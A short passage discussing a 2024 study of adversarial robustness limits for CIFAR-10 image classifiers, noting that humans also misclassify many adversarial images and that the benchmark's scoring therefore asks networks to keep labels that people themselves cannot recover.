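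*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network with 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation radius. People also failed to classify many of the adversarial pictures that this network got wrong. The network changed its answer on these pictures, so they are not examples of under-sensitivity. But the benchmark counts each change as an error, so a perfect score would require a network to keep the original label on pictures that people can no longer classify correctly.
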